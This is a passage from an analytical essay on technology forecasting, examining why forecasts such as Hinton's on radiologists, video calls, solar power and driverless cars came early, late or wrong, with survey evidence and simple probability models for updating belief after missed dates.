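| AI help, same number of scans | 23 | 67 | 90 |
| AI help, 25 per cent more scans | 29 | 83 | 112 |
| AI reads alone, 25 per cent more scans | 0 | 83 | 83 |

If AI helped radiologists read scans, a rise in scans as large as the recent rise in caseloads would more than use up the time saved. If AI read every scan alone, the number of scans would have to grow by 50 per cent to keep the same number of radiologists busy, much as banks needed more branches to keep the same number of tellers.

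The one-third figure is an average, and some radiologists do little except read scans. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded the company Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he had read 150 to 200 studies per night shift for a decade. Software that could read scans alone would threaten that job much more than one spent with surgeons and patients.

Hinton's other reason was that demand for health care is elastic, meaning people use much more of it when it gets cheaper. This probably explains less than he suggests. Suppose a scan costs $300, of which $100 pays the radiologist to read it. If AI halves the reading time and the saving reaches the buyer, the price falls to $250. The number of scans would then have to double to keep radiologists' reading hours the same, which is a lot to expect from a price cut of one-sixth. Demand was also rising because Americans were getting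 older and more of them had health insurance. Faster reading has a stronger effect where a shortage of radiologists is causing delays. The New Republic's article mentioned centres with backlogs of months, where radiologists can use each hour saved to read more scans.

The law also requires a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid, the US government's main health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. It is unclear who would be responsible if software working alone missed a cancer. Mousa adds that insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis, since one faulty program could harm many patients, and that developers need new approval when they retrain a model. These rules keep a doctor involved but do less to protect the doctor's working hours, because the final read could become a quick glance at a finished report.

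### Whether replacement is late or the mechanism was wrong

When Big Technology asked Hinton whether he was simply early, he said yes, "way early". On this view, software will keep improving while radiologists stay about as good as they are, and payers will eventually stop buying a human opinion that adds nothing. DAMO RADAR and the jump in chatbot scores both support the first part of this argument. But Hinton now says he doesn't know for sure whether there will be more or fewer radiologists than today.

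The other reading is that the forecast confused a task with a job, and would have failed even if the software had arrived on time. The radiologist John Mongan told The Pennsylvania Gazette, in *Premature Autopsy*, that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology". Gans goes further, citing the health of the profession as a reason to be confident that AI will not displace people in other jobs.

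Hinton implied that hospitals would need far fewer radiologists if software read scans better than they do. Until 2026, no software could do so for a broad range of scans, and the law still required a doctor for the kinds of scans that software did read better. Ten years of rising radiologist employment are good evidence against his date and his advice, but they hardly test the conditional claim.

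A better test would compare AI alone with AI plus a radiologist on ordinary patients and track those patients' outcomes. Langlotz imagines software that finds 95 per cent of lung nodules and radiologists who find 90 per cent. The radiologist is still useful because people catch some of the nodules that the software misses. But people also overrule software when it is right and accept its answer when it is wrong. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing incorrect AI predictions. If radiologists' changes came to do more harm than good, there would be no medical reason for them to read the scans, and they would be left with the other parts of their job.

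The figures to watch after that are about work and pay.

| Observation | Replacement is late | The job mechanism was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' total reading hours as AI improves | Fall, even though scans increase | Hold up, or other work replaces them |
| Hiring where a payer accepts scans that no doctor has read | Falls within a few years | Stays about the same |
| Pay for radiologists who only read scans | Falls first, before total numbers do | Keeps pace with other radiologists' pay |
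| Vacancies once software drafts most reports | Disappear while caseloads still grow | Persist |

Radiologist hiring would be most informative in places where a payer accepts scans that no doctor has read, because radiologists there would lack the legal protection and the other explanations could be tested. Total employment is the least informative measure in the short run, because the shortage is so large that scan reading could speed up for several years before a single radiologist lost a job.

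## What set the pace in these cases

The table compares one forecast from each of the eight cases.

| Forecast | Made | Target | Reached | Miss | Missing when the forecast was made | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video calls replace telephone calls (Molnar) | 1969 | 2000 | Video calls common in 2020 | 20 years late | Cheap cameras, fast connections, other users | Partly right |
| A motor on every factory machine (Dunn) | 1904 | "Soon" | 1920s | Up to 20 years late | Redesigned machine tools, new buildings, cheap current | Right |
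| Businesses use less paper (Giuliano) | 1975 | 1980 | 2001 | 21 years late | Cheap digital storage, better screens, workers used to them | Right, after a long rise in paper use |
| US online sales of $184bn (Forrester) | 1999 | 2004 | 2011 | 7 years late | Cheap delivery of everyday goods | Right |
| Machines cause lasting mass unemployment (Ad Hoc Committee) | 1964 | Already beginning | Not reached | More than 60 years so far | Machines able to do nearly all human work cheaply | Wrong for the machines of the time |
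| 657 GW of new solar panels a year (IEA) | 2022 | 2040 | 2025 | 15 years early | Very little | Right |
| Public rides in driverless cars (Brin) | 2012 | 2017 | 2020 | 3 years late | Enough miles to find rare failures | Right |
| Software reads scans better than radiologists (Hinton) | 2016 | 2021 to 2026 | 2026, for abdominal CT only | 5 years late on the first date, open for other scans | A way to learn without hand-labelled images | Right for abdominal CT, untested for jobs |

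Some of the misses would change if the table used a different forecast. Forrester's 1998 forecast was roughly on time by one definition of retail, and the solar figure comes from a scenario that the IEA did not offer as a forecast.

Giuliano, Forrester, Brin and Hinton all chose a date five years ahead, though Hinton allowed that it might take ten. Their forecasts took 26, 12, 8 and 10 years respectively to come true, and Hinton's had by then come true for only one type of scan. Paper, shopping, cars and medical images have little in common, so the shared five-year estimate probably reflects how far ahead people like to plan.

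### Six causes of delay

Most of the delays had more than one cause. One was that old equipment was still worth using. This was probably the main reason electric motors were adopted late, although historians disagree about how much it mattered. It also kept operators at switchboards in small towns, where an automatic exchange saved little.

Factories, offices and AT&T also had to reorganise their work before they benefited from the new machines, which caused the delay that the J-curve describes. Hospitals have barely begun this reorganisation.

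Missing complementary products delayed video calls, electric motors, the paperless office and online groceries. The missing product often came from people with other aims. To get his date right, Molnar would have had to forecast the home internet connection, which was developed independently of the Picturephone.

Reliability mattered most for driverless cars, and less for software that reads scans. Money shortens the delay in making a system reliable less than it shortens the other delays, because engineers need a great many rides to find rare failures.

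Law and liability slowed the same two technologies, through permits for robotaxis and payment rules for scans. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) describes a similar delay in digital music. The MP3 format made music files small enough to send over a network, and Napster, an early file-sharing service, showed that people wanted them. But the trade lacked the licences and payment systems that would make it legal, and a workable business came only after the companies involved negotiated them.

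The last cause is dependence on what other people do. A picture telephone is useful only if other people own one, and a bet on a crash pays off only when other traders sell. The same dependence can speed up adoption later, as Forrester expected of online shopping.

Smaller obstacles inside organisations add to all of these. Digitopoly lists purchasing rules, compatibility checks, training and staff who prefer their routines. VideaHealth sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists welcomed the help, but they bought the software mainly because it drew coloured overlays they could show to patients, who often leave with a diagnosis and no treatment. A test of the software's accuracy could not have predicted that reason for buying it.

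People knew about several of these obstacles when the forecasts were made, but did not estimate how many years they would take to overcome. Duncan said in 1904 that toolmakers would have to redesign their machines, BusinessWeek wrote in 1975 that offices would have to reorganise, and Forrester itself said in 1998 that nobody had a feasible way to distribute groceries.

The six causes explain why machines took so long to take over particular tasks, such as connecting calls, but not why mass unemployment failed to appear after 1964.

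### Why solar power was different

By the 2000s, solar panels faced few of these obstacles. The IEA was projecting new installations, so its figures did not depend on anyone closing an old power station. Panels produce the same electricity customers already use, so they don't have to reorganise anything. The first buyer also gets as much from a panel as the millionth. A broken panel loses a little output and rarely hurts anyone, so manufacturers did not need years of safety data. Governments were mostly paying people to buy panels. The main obstacle was price, which fell along the experience curve as production grew.

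Solar power spread slowly at first. Bell Labs made the first silicon solar cell in 1954, and Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimate in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* that solar power took an average of 56 years to reach a country, longer than electricity itself. For most of that time, panels were too expensive for ordinary use. Some obstacles may return, because a grid that gets much of its power from the sun needs storage and more power lines.

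### Three conditions at three years each

Suppose an effect needs three things, such as a better product, a change in the law and a reorganised workplace, and each has a median delay of three years, or an even chance of being ready by then. Suppose also that the delays are exponential, so each thing's chance of being ready within the next year stays at about 21 per cent however long people have already waited.

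If work on all three starts now and runs side by side, the chance that all are ready within *t* years is

(1 − 2^(−t/3))³

By year three, each condition has an even chance of being ready, so the chance that all three are ready is one in eight. That chance reaches one half at about 6.8 years.

If each can start only when the one before it is finished, the chance becomes

1 − 2^(−t/3) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = 0.231t

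The probability that all three successive delays have ended reaches one half at about 11.6 years. Adding the three medians gives nine years, which is too low, because medians generally don't add up. Exponential delays are sometimes very long, so the average delay is 4.3 years even though the median is three. The averages do add up, to 13 years.

| Years from now | One condition ready | All three, side by side | All three, one after another |
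|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 6 | 75% | 42% | 16% |
| 9 | 88% | 67% | 34% |
| 12 | 94% | 82% | 52% |

A forecaster who considers only one condition will predict three years. If three conditions must be met one after another, that forecast has a 3 per cent chance of being right. A fourth condition would add about one year to the median if it ran alongside the others, and more than four years if it came after them.

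The factories of 1904 needed cheap electricity, new machine tools and new buildings, and different people could work on these at the same time. Waymo's steps in a new city, from mapping to tests with drivers to tests without them, mostly have to happen in order. Replacing radiologists would also happen largely in order, because payers are unlikely to accept scans read only by software until the software has a proven record, and hospitals are unlikely to reorganise before payers agree.

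These figures assume that the delays are independent, which they rarely are. A boom or a pandemic can speed up several conditions at once. If the three delays were always equal, the median would be three years when they run side by side and nine when they run in sequence. Conditions also influence each other. For example, toolmakers redesign machines sooner when factories are asking for them.

### How long technologies take to arrive

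*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention on average. The 2010 journal version gives 45 years. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average delay of 42 years and a median of 37.

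Few countries recorded when a technology arrived, so these economists inferred the date from how its use grew. On a logarithmic scale, the curve of use climbs steeply just after arrival and then bends towards a straight line, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently. Comin and Mestieri discarded about a third of their estimates because they were too imprecise or put a technology's arrival well before its invention.

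| Technology | Starting date used | Average lag, Comin and Mestieri | Average lag, Fink and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 117 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 49 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | Not included | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 6 years |
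| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | Not included | 2 years |

These lags run from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, so they are not comparable with the misses in the first table, which mostly concern wide use. Electricity arrived in the United States almost at once, with Edison's Pearl Street power station in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1919. The averages also mostly describe poor countries, since about two-thirds of Comin and Mestieri's data come from countries in the poorest third of the world.

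Adoption lags have shortened in both rich and poor countries. By Comin and Mestieri's trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 typically took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach any other, while one invented in 1970 took about 12 and 16 years. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that poorer countries have caught up three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on older ones. But Comin and Mestieri estimate that countries outside the West use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as Western countries do, and that this gap is wider for newer technologies.

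Fink and colleagues say that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented since 2000, but they estimate seven years for 3G and two for 4G, the two newest. Part of the shortening may come from the method. The data for 4G end in 2023, when it was 14 years old, so a 50-year lag could not have been observed. Fink and colleagues also count 4G from its commercial launch but solar power from a laboratory cell.

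Artificial intelligence fits the trend so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says Americans have taken it up faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. Anthropic (2025), which sells AI models, reported that 40 per cent of US employees used AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023. It said this was because AI runs on equipment people already own and needs no special training. Firms have been slower than their workers to adopt it, as they were with electricity and the personal computer, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026).

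The lags vary too widely for the average to help much in setting a date. In Comin and Mestieri's estimates, the middle 80 per cent run from 8 to 82 years. Comin and Hobijn traced 54 per cent of the variation to differences between technologies and 18 per cent to differences between countries, so a forecaster mainly needs to know which past technologies the new one resembles. Every technology in these studies also succeeded, so their average gives the delay only if the mechanism is real, a flaw Elton found in standard forecasting methods.

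### Amara's law

Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, is known for saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978. It also quotes the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote in 1965 that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. Licklider called this "a modern maxim", so the idea was already circulating.

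Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984, told the writer Matt Ridley that the first version of Amara's law was probably buried in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. According to Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, Saffo added that Amara considered it an observation and was uncomfortable having a law named after him.

The law follows from simple arithmetic if people expect steady growth and use grows along an S-curve instead. The table compares an S-curve with two forecasts in which use grows by a fixed number of percentage points a year.

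| Years after launch | Actual share of users | Forecast at 3 points a year | Forecast at 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| 10 | 18% | 30% | 50% |
| 15 | 50% | 45% | 75% |
| 20 | 82% | 60% | 100% |

The first forecaster's estimates are too high for ten years and too low by year 15, which fits Amara's law. The more excited forecaster's estimates are too high throughout, so the second half of the law, that people underestimate long-run effects, holds only for people whose early enthusiasm was moderate.

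Digitopoly has another explanation for the second half. Over decades, many firms and users build on each other's work and produce effects that nobody could have designed, as they did with the commercial internet after 1995. This is plausible, but a test of dated forecasts will mostly miss these effects because forecasters did not think of them.

The first half of the law fits seven of the eight cases compared at the start of this section, all but solar power. This support is weaker than it sounds, because famous cases tend to be ones where the predicted change came late. The evidence for the second half is mixed. McKinsey badly underestimated mobile phones, and Brooks's date for robotaxis in San Francisco was eight years too late. But Molnar was too optimistic over 31 years, and Keynes's fifteen-hour week still looks too optimistic after almost a century.

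The pattern did not appear when Mullins analysed a larger sample of 423 past forecasts. Long-term forecasts were equally likely to put an event too early or too late, and accuracy was about the same for forecasts ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years ahead. Mullins tested the dates of events, not the size of their effects, so the analysis does not refute Amara. But it gives no reason to move every long-range date earlier.

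Anyone using the law to set a date also has to decide how long the short run lasts. Ridley suggests that people expect too much of an innovation in its first ten years, too little over the first twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. He applied this to driverless cars soon after the program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017. He expected ten years of disappointment, then driverless cars "popping up everywhere" ten years after that. The disappointment came within a few years, and by October 2026 Waymo was carrying passengers in 15 cities. Ridley seems to have been right about the order of events but to have expected them too late.

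## Telling a late forecast from a wrong one

When a forecast's date passes and the predicted event hasn't happened, a late forecast looks the same as a wrong one. Famous cases can't show which is more common, because people choose them knowing how they ended. Several researchers have avoided this problem by taking a whole list of old forecasts and checking every one they could.

### Checking whole lists

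In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for simply wrong, and 5 for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent were. According to the Bell Labs summary of the paper, at least 55 per cent of the innovations had not happened by the end of the century.

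The experts gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, while no other field got much more than half right. Albright's explanation is that in 1967 people could already see computing and communication equipment improving and getting cheaper year after year.

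The scale has a separate score for lateness, but averaging the scores can make a forecast look late when nobody on the panel thought it was. If half the panel thinks a forecast came true (2) and half thinks it was wrong (4), the average is 3, or "not yet". A forecast can also fail without being late in any useful sense. American engineers had dug a large crater with a nuclear explosion in 1962, five years before Kahn and Wiener's book. The capability already existed, but people didn't want the fallout, and more time would not have changed their minds.

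Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, asked whether they meant that so many would come true. Kahn and Wiener also published a list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies chances of between 17 and 83 per cent, so they must have given the innovations on the main list chances above 83 per cent. On this reading they were very overconfident, since fewer than half of their likely innovations arrived on time. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. But Muehlhauser notes that many items were vague, and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 for comparable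 estimates.

Older forecasts did about as well. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of a set of American predictions had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Similarly, 1960s forecasters of automation were more accurate about the machines than about their effect on jobs.

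Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counted a forecast as a success if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A 1967 forecast for 2000 would therefore pass if the event came between about 1990 and 2010. Of the 435 forecasts that Mullins could check, 152 (35 per cent) passed. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts passed in 12 of 32 cases, and those from a 1964 RAND Corporation survey of experts passed in 11 of 61. All other forecasts counted as failures, whether the event came outside the allowed range or never came.

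*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared forecasting methods. Experts predicted the most events that eventually happened, but forecasts from numerical trends had the most accurate dates. This is some of the best evidence that being right about whether something will happen but wrong about when is a general pattern, not just a feature of well-known stories. Vague forecasts may account for part of the pattern, because they come true more easily. Some of the RAND experts' forecasts seemed to describe things that already existed, such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers, like the bazooka, which dates from 1942.

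Fye and colleagues also found, as Mullins did, that forecast dates were too late as often as they were too early. But a researcher can measure the error in a date only after the event has happened, so this comparison leaves out events that have not happened. Suppose that of 100 forecasts for the year 2000, 30 came true before 2000, 30 came true after 2000 and 40 have not come true. The measured errors are balanced, yet 70 of the 100 forecasters expected the event too soon or were wrong altogether. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post about old predictions, gives the impression that futurists judged fairly well what would be feasible but were often too optimistic about dates. That is compatible with the balanced errors once the missing events are included.

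The largest record comes from Japan, where the government has run a survey about every five years since 1971 using the Delphi method, in which organisers ask a group of experts the same questions twice and show them the group's answers in between. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes a review of the first five surveys, which contained 4,320 topics, some repeated between surveys. Panels of experts judged whether each topic had been fully, partly or not realised by the end of 2009, and found that about 70 per cent had been at least partly realised. *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, covers 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s and also reports a share of about 70 per cent.

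| Set of forecasts | What counted as success | Share | Treatment of late events |
|---|---|---|---|
| American predictions, 1890 to 1940 (Wise) | Fulfilled or on the way | Under half | Success |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations (Albright) | Good and timely, on the panel's average score | About 45% | Failure, though a panellist could choose "not yet" |
| 435 long-range forecasts (Mullins) | Within 30 per cent of the forecast period | 35% | Failure if outside that margin |
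| Japanese surveys, 1971 to 1992 (Yokoo) | At least partly realised by 2009 | About 70% | Success |
| Japanese surveys of the 1990s (未来工学研究所) | At least partly realised by about 2022 | About 70% | Success |

The two Japanese reviews ignored dates and found a success rate about twice as high as Mullins did. The difference, about 35 points, isn't a reliable measure of the share of forecasts that were right but badly timed, because the lists cover different subjects and the Japanese panels were lenient. By the end of 2009, for example, they had rated as "partially realized" a forecast that human efforts would help bring the earth's heat budget into balance.

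### How many forecasts are never right

The Japanese surveys can be used to estimate how many forecasts will never come true, because the reviewers judged old and recent surveys at the same time. In 2009 the 1971 survey was 38 years old and the 1992 survey was 17. If the unrealised topics were merely late, fewer should remain in the older survey. With a median further wait of 20 years, for example, the extra 21 years would have cut the unrealised share from 30 per cent to about 15. Yokoo found that the unrealised share doesn't shrink with age, although the share of topics that are fully rather than partly realised grows.

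So roughly 30 per cent of the topics were either wrong or so late that they still hadn't come true after four decades. The surveys asked about different things, which weakens this estimate. The first two had more topics about society, and those may fail more often than topics about machines.

The panels also gave reasons for the failures. Technical problems were the most common, and for medical topics they accounted for more than 75 per cent. In energy, transport and space, cost was often a major obstacle. In communications, a rival technology had often done the job instead. The 1992 survey forecast that ISDN, a system for sending digital data over telephone lines, would connect almost every country by 2004. Almost every country did get digital connections, but through the internet.

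Some forecasts were too pessimistic. In the 1992 survey, experts put 46 topics in the life sciences later than 2010, and 29 of them were at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early. The most striking case is cloning. Experts in 1971 expected researchers to be able to clone laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. In the 1997 survey, experts put the cloning of livestock from body cells at 2015, but just after they answered, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way. Yokoo blames the use of the median answer, which leaves out the minority who see a breakthrough coming.

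Asking the experts again doesn't help much with dates. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared answers before and after the second round. The median date moved in about a fifth of the topics, usually two or three years later. In about half the topics, the range of answers narrowed to around five years. A few years is a small correction when forecasts typically miss by a decade or more, and a narrower range only shows that the experts agree more closely.

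Experts can also stop forecasting something that is going to happen. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched all the Japanese surveys for topics that mention artificial intelligence and found 13 in the 1987 survey, none in the ninth survey (about 2010), and 44 in the 2025 survey. Anyone who concluded from the ninth survey that the idea had failed would have given up on it just before it began to work.

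### How experts explain a missed date

In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on specialists who had forecast the future of the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada. About five years after their forecasts, he asked them how far they agreed with various explanations of what had happened. Those who had been wrong were more inclined to say they had been unlucky on timing.

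The experts who were wrong about Canada had expected Quebec to leave. In the referendum of October 1995, 49.4 per cent of Quebec's voters chose independence, so those experts could say, with some justice, that a break-up had nearly happened and might still. After South Africa held its first election open to all races in 1994, it was much harder to argue that white rule was about to recover.

Tetlock thought the defence was sometimes valid. Some forecasters understand the forces at work and misjudge only the date, and they would be wrong to drop a sound theory after one missed deadline. But an expert with a bad theory can offer the same defence.

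Tetlock later ran a much longer study, which followed experts' political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the resulting book, describes how experts excused their failed forecasts. They often said their own prediction had been a near miss, but almost none of them made the same allowance for people who had predicted something else. Some said the questions covered too short a period and long-run trends would prove them right. But these experts had very different politics and expected the world to move in different directions, so only a few of them could be right in the long run.

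### What waiting should cost

A forecaster who has waited in vain should become less sure of the mechanism, and it is possible to calculate by how much. Let *p* be the starting belief that the mechanism is real, and let *m* be the median delay if it is. Suppose again that the delay is exponential. After *t* years without the event, the belief should be

p × 2^(−t/m) ÷ (p × 2^(−t/m) + 1 − p)

A forecaster is 80 per cent sure that a mechanism is real and expects a median delay of ten years if it is. Ten years pass without the predicted effect. A real mechanism had an even chance of producing the effect by then, so the 80 per cent falls to 40. The 20 per cent for a false mechanism stays the same, because a false mechanism would never produce the effect. The probability that the mechanism is real is now 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent.

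| Years without the event | Belief that the mechanism is real | Chance of the event in the next ten years | Further wait until the event is more likely than not to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 14 years |
| 10 | 67% | 33% | 20 years |
| 20 | 50% | 25% | Never |
| 30 | 33% | 17% | Never |

This is easier to do in odds. The forecaster starts at four to one in favour, and every ten years without the event halves the odds, to two to one, then one to one, then one to two.

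The table shows why a forecaster can honestly say "ten years away" for decades. If the mechanism is real and the delay is exponentially distributed, the median remaining wait is always ten years, however long people have already waited. But the forecaster's confidence that the mechanism is real should fall as the years pass without the event. Someone who says "ten years away" in 1990, 2000 and 2010 and is 80 per cent sure of the mechanism each time has ignored the evidence of twenty years in which the event didn't happen.

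Many experts come close to that. Tetlock sorted his experts into "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many small ones. According to Collins, when events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs 59 per cent as far as the arithmetic required and hedgehogs 19 per cent. Some hedgehogs moved the wrong way. At those rates, after ten years in the example, a fox would have gone from 80 to 72 per cent and a hedgehog to 77, when both should have been at 67. Most of the experts also calculated the odds as though their own view of the world were certainly correct, which is the same as setting *p* to 100 per cent and means that no delay, however long, would change their minds.

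A forecaster who is unsure of the median delay can reasonably keep more belief in the mechanism when the event is late, but should also have given it a lower chance of happening early. Suppose the forecaster thinks the median delay is equally likely to be ten years or forty. After 30 years without the event, belief in the mechanism falls only to 59 per cent, instead of 33, and most of that belief is now in the forty-year version. But the forecaster should have put the chance of the event within the first ten years at 26 per cent, not 40. A forecaster who promises quick results and then, after the deadline, says the delay could be forty years has changed the assumptions behind the forecast.

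What has happened during the wait matters a great deal as evidence, as well as how long the wait has been. Suppose that after twenty years the forecaster's belief in the mechanism has fallen to 50 per cent, and engineers then reach a milestone that is four times as likely if the mechanism is real as if it is not. The odds rise from evens to four to one, which brings the forecaster back to 80 per cent.

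### Four tests

One sign that a forecast is late rather than wrong is that the intermediate steps have appeared in a sensible order. If a mechanism is real, some of its parts should start working before the whole does. But those steps have to address whatever is holding the effect back. The Rocket Belt flew for 21 seconds, which did nothing to solve the problem of fuel weight. In computing, the main obstacle was the cost of equipment, which had already been falling for years when Kahn and Wiener made their forecasts.

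When nobody can yet say whether something is feasible, *Futurism's Track Record* proposes watching whether informed people come to believe it is as knowledge grows. Its example is machines with general intelligence, which more intellectuals thought possible in 1980 than in 1955. This is a weaker sign than a working part, since the cloning experts moved away from the right answer over 26 years.

Something missing can always be found after a forecast fails, so a missing condition means more as an explanation if someone named it before the deadline passed. Duncan did this in 1904 when he said that toolmakers would have to redesign their machines around the motor. The effect should also follow fairly soon once the condition is met. By the mid-2000s cheap cameras and fast connections had removed the usual explanation for the failure of video calls, but people went on making few of them for another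 fifteen years, which counts against anyone who thought cost was the only problem.

A forecast was wrong rather than late if something other than its stated cause produced the predicted effect. In the nineteenth century, both supporters and opponents of the railway expected it to replace the horse. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko points out in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905. Cars, lorries and buses then replaced them, so the railway forecast was wrong, not seventy years early. Similarly, diesel engines replaced steam on most of the lines that Edison had expected to electrify.

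Whether a forecast was late or wrong depends on how narrowly the forecaster stated the cause. Respondents to the Japanese surveys of 1987 and 1992 expected large solar cells made of amorphous silicon, a cheap form of silicon, to turn more than 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity by 1998 and 2004 respectively. Ordinary panels now exceed that figure, but they use crystalline silicon, and amorphous cells remain well below it. The forecasts were therefore wrong about amorphous silicon, though the same forecasts about solar cells in general would only have been late. By 2009 the survey's organisers had stopped specifying amorphous silicon in the question.

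Does the new date have a limit? Hinton's forecast about radiologists went from five or ten years to a range ending in 2038 and then to no date at all, which makes it safer each time and less useful. A forecaster can work out a limit from the numbers they started with. Belief in the mechanism falls to 50 per cent after

m × log₂(p ÷ (1 − p)) years

which is two median delays for someone who starts 80 per cent sure, a little over three for someone 90 per cent sure, and a little over four for someone 95 per cent sure. If the median delay is ten years, even the last of these should stop calling the mechanism probable after about 42 years, unless something else has happened in its favour.

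### The tests on three forecasts

| | Public rides in driverless cars | A way to stop cancer spreading | Machines cause lasting mass unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Brin, 2012, for 2017 | Japanese survey, 1977, for 1993 | Ad Hoc Committee, 1964, already beginning |
| Steps in order | Yes | Some | No |
| Missing condition named in advance | Yes | No | No |
| Effect came from the stated cause | Yes, with some human help | No cause stated | Effect has not come |
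| Limit on the new date | Not needed | No | No |
| Judgement | Late | Undecided | Wrong about the machines of the time |

Brin's forecast was clearly late rather than wrong. Google's cars went from test drives with trained staff on board to public rides without them, and Waymo's software does the driving, as Brin expected. Kalra and Paddock had pointed out the missing condition, a very large number of miles driven, in 2016, a year before the deadline. If remote staff had been steering the cars most of the time, the forecast would have been wrong about the mechanism, even though passengers were getting rides.

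The Japanese surveys have repeatedly asked when doctors will be able to stop cancer from spreading to other parts of the body. In 1982, 1987 and 1992, organisers put the question under both medicine and life science, and the two groups of experts gave different dates.

| Survey | Forecast date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
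| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 2009 | 2023 for the technique, 2032 for general use | 14 or 23 |

The forecast date moved back by about as much time as had passed, so the goal stayed 15 to 20 years away for more than three decades. Suppose an expert in 1977 was 80 per cent sure that the goal was possible, with a median delay of 16 years. By 2009, twice that time had passed without success, and the expert should have been only 50 per cent sure that it was possible.

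Doctors had become better at finding some cancers early, and biologists understood better how cells become cancerous. But the panels attributed the delay only to technical difficulty, which doesn't help anyone know what to watch for. The forecast also predicts an effect without specifying a type of drug or the process in the body that the drug would block, so it is hard to see what could prove it wrong. Drugs given after surgery do reduce the risk that some cancers will come back elsewhere, and a lenient panel might therefore call the forecast partly realised. A narrower forecast, about one kind of drug and one kind of cancer, would be much easier to judge.

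The 1964 memorandum on automation counts as wrong rather than late because unemployment fell and growth in output per hour later slowed, the opposite of what it forecast. The signers blamed the machines of their day and set no date. If they were 80 per cent sure of the forecast and allowed a generous median delay of ten years, their belief should have fallen to about 5 per cent after 62 years.

That figure applies to the machines the signers described. Someone who expects mass unemployment from today's AI is predicting a different cause, so the calculation needs a new start date and a new median delay. That forecaster can't count the 1964 memorandum as an early forecast of the same event.

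## What AI forecasts say about capability and about adoption

Published forecasts for advanced AI range from 2027 to well into the next century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because many of them are predicting different events. Some give the year when a system will be able to do a kind of work, some the year when companies will be able to buy it, and some the year when its use will have changed the economy.

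### Surveys

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* describes it as the largest survey of its kind. In the combined forecast, machines had an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and an even chance of being able to do every occupation by 2116.

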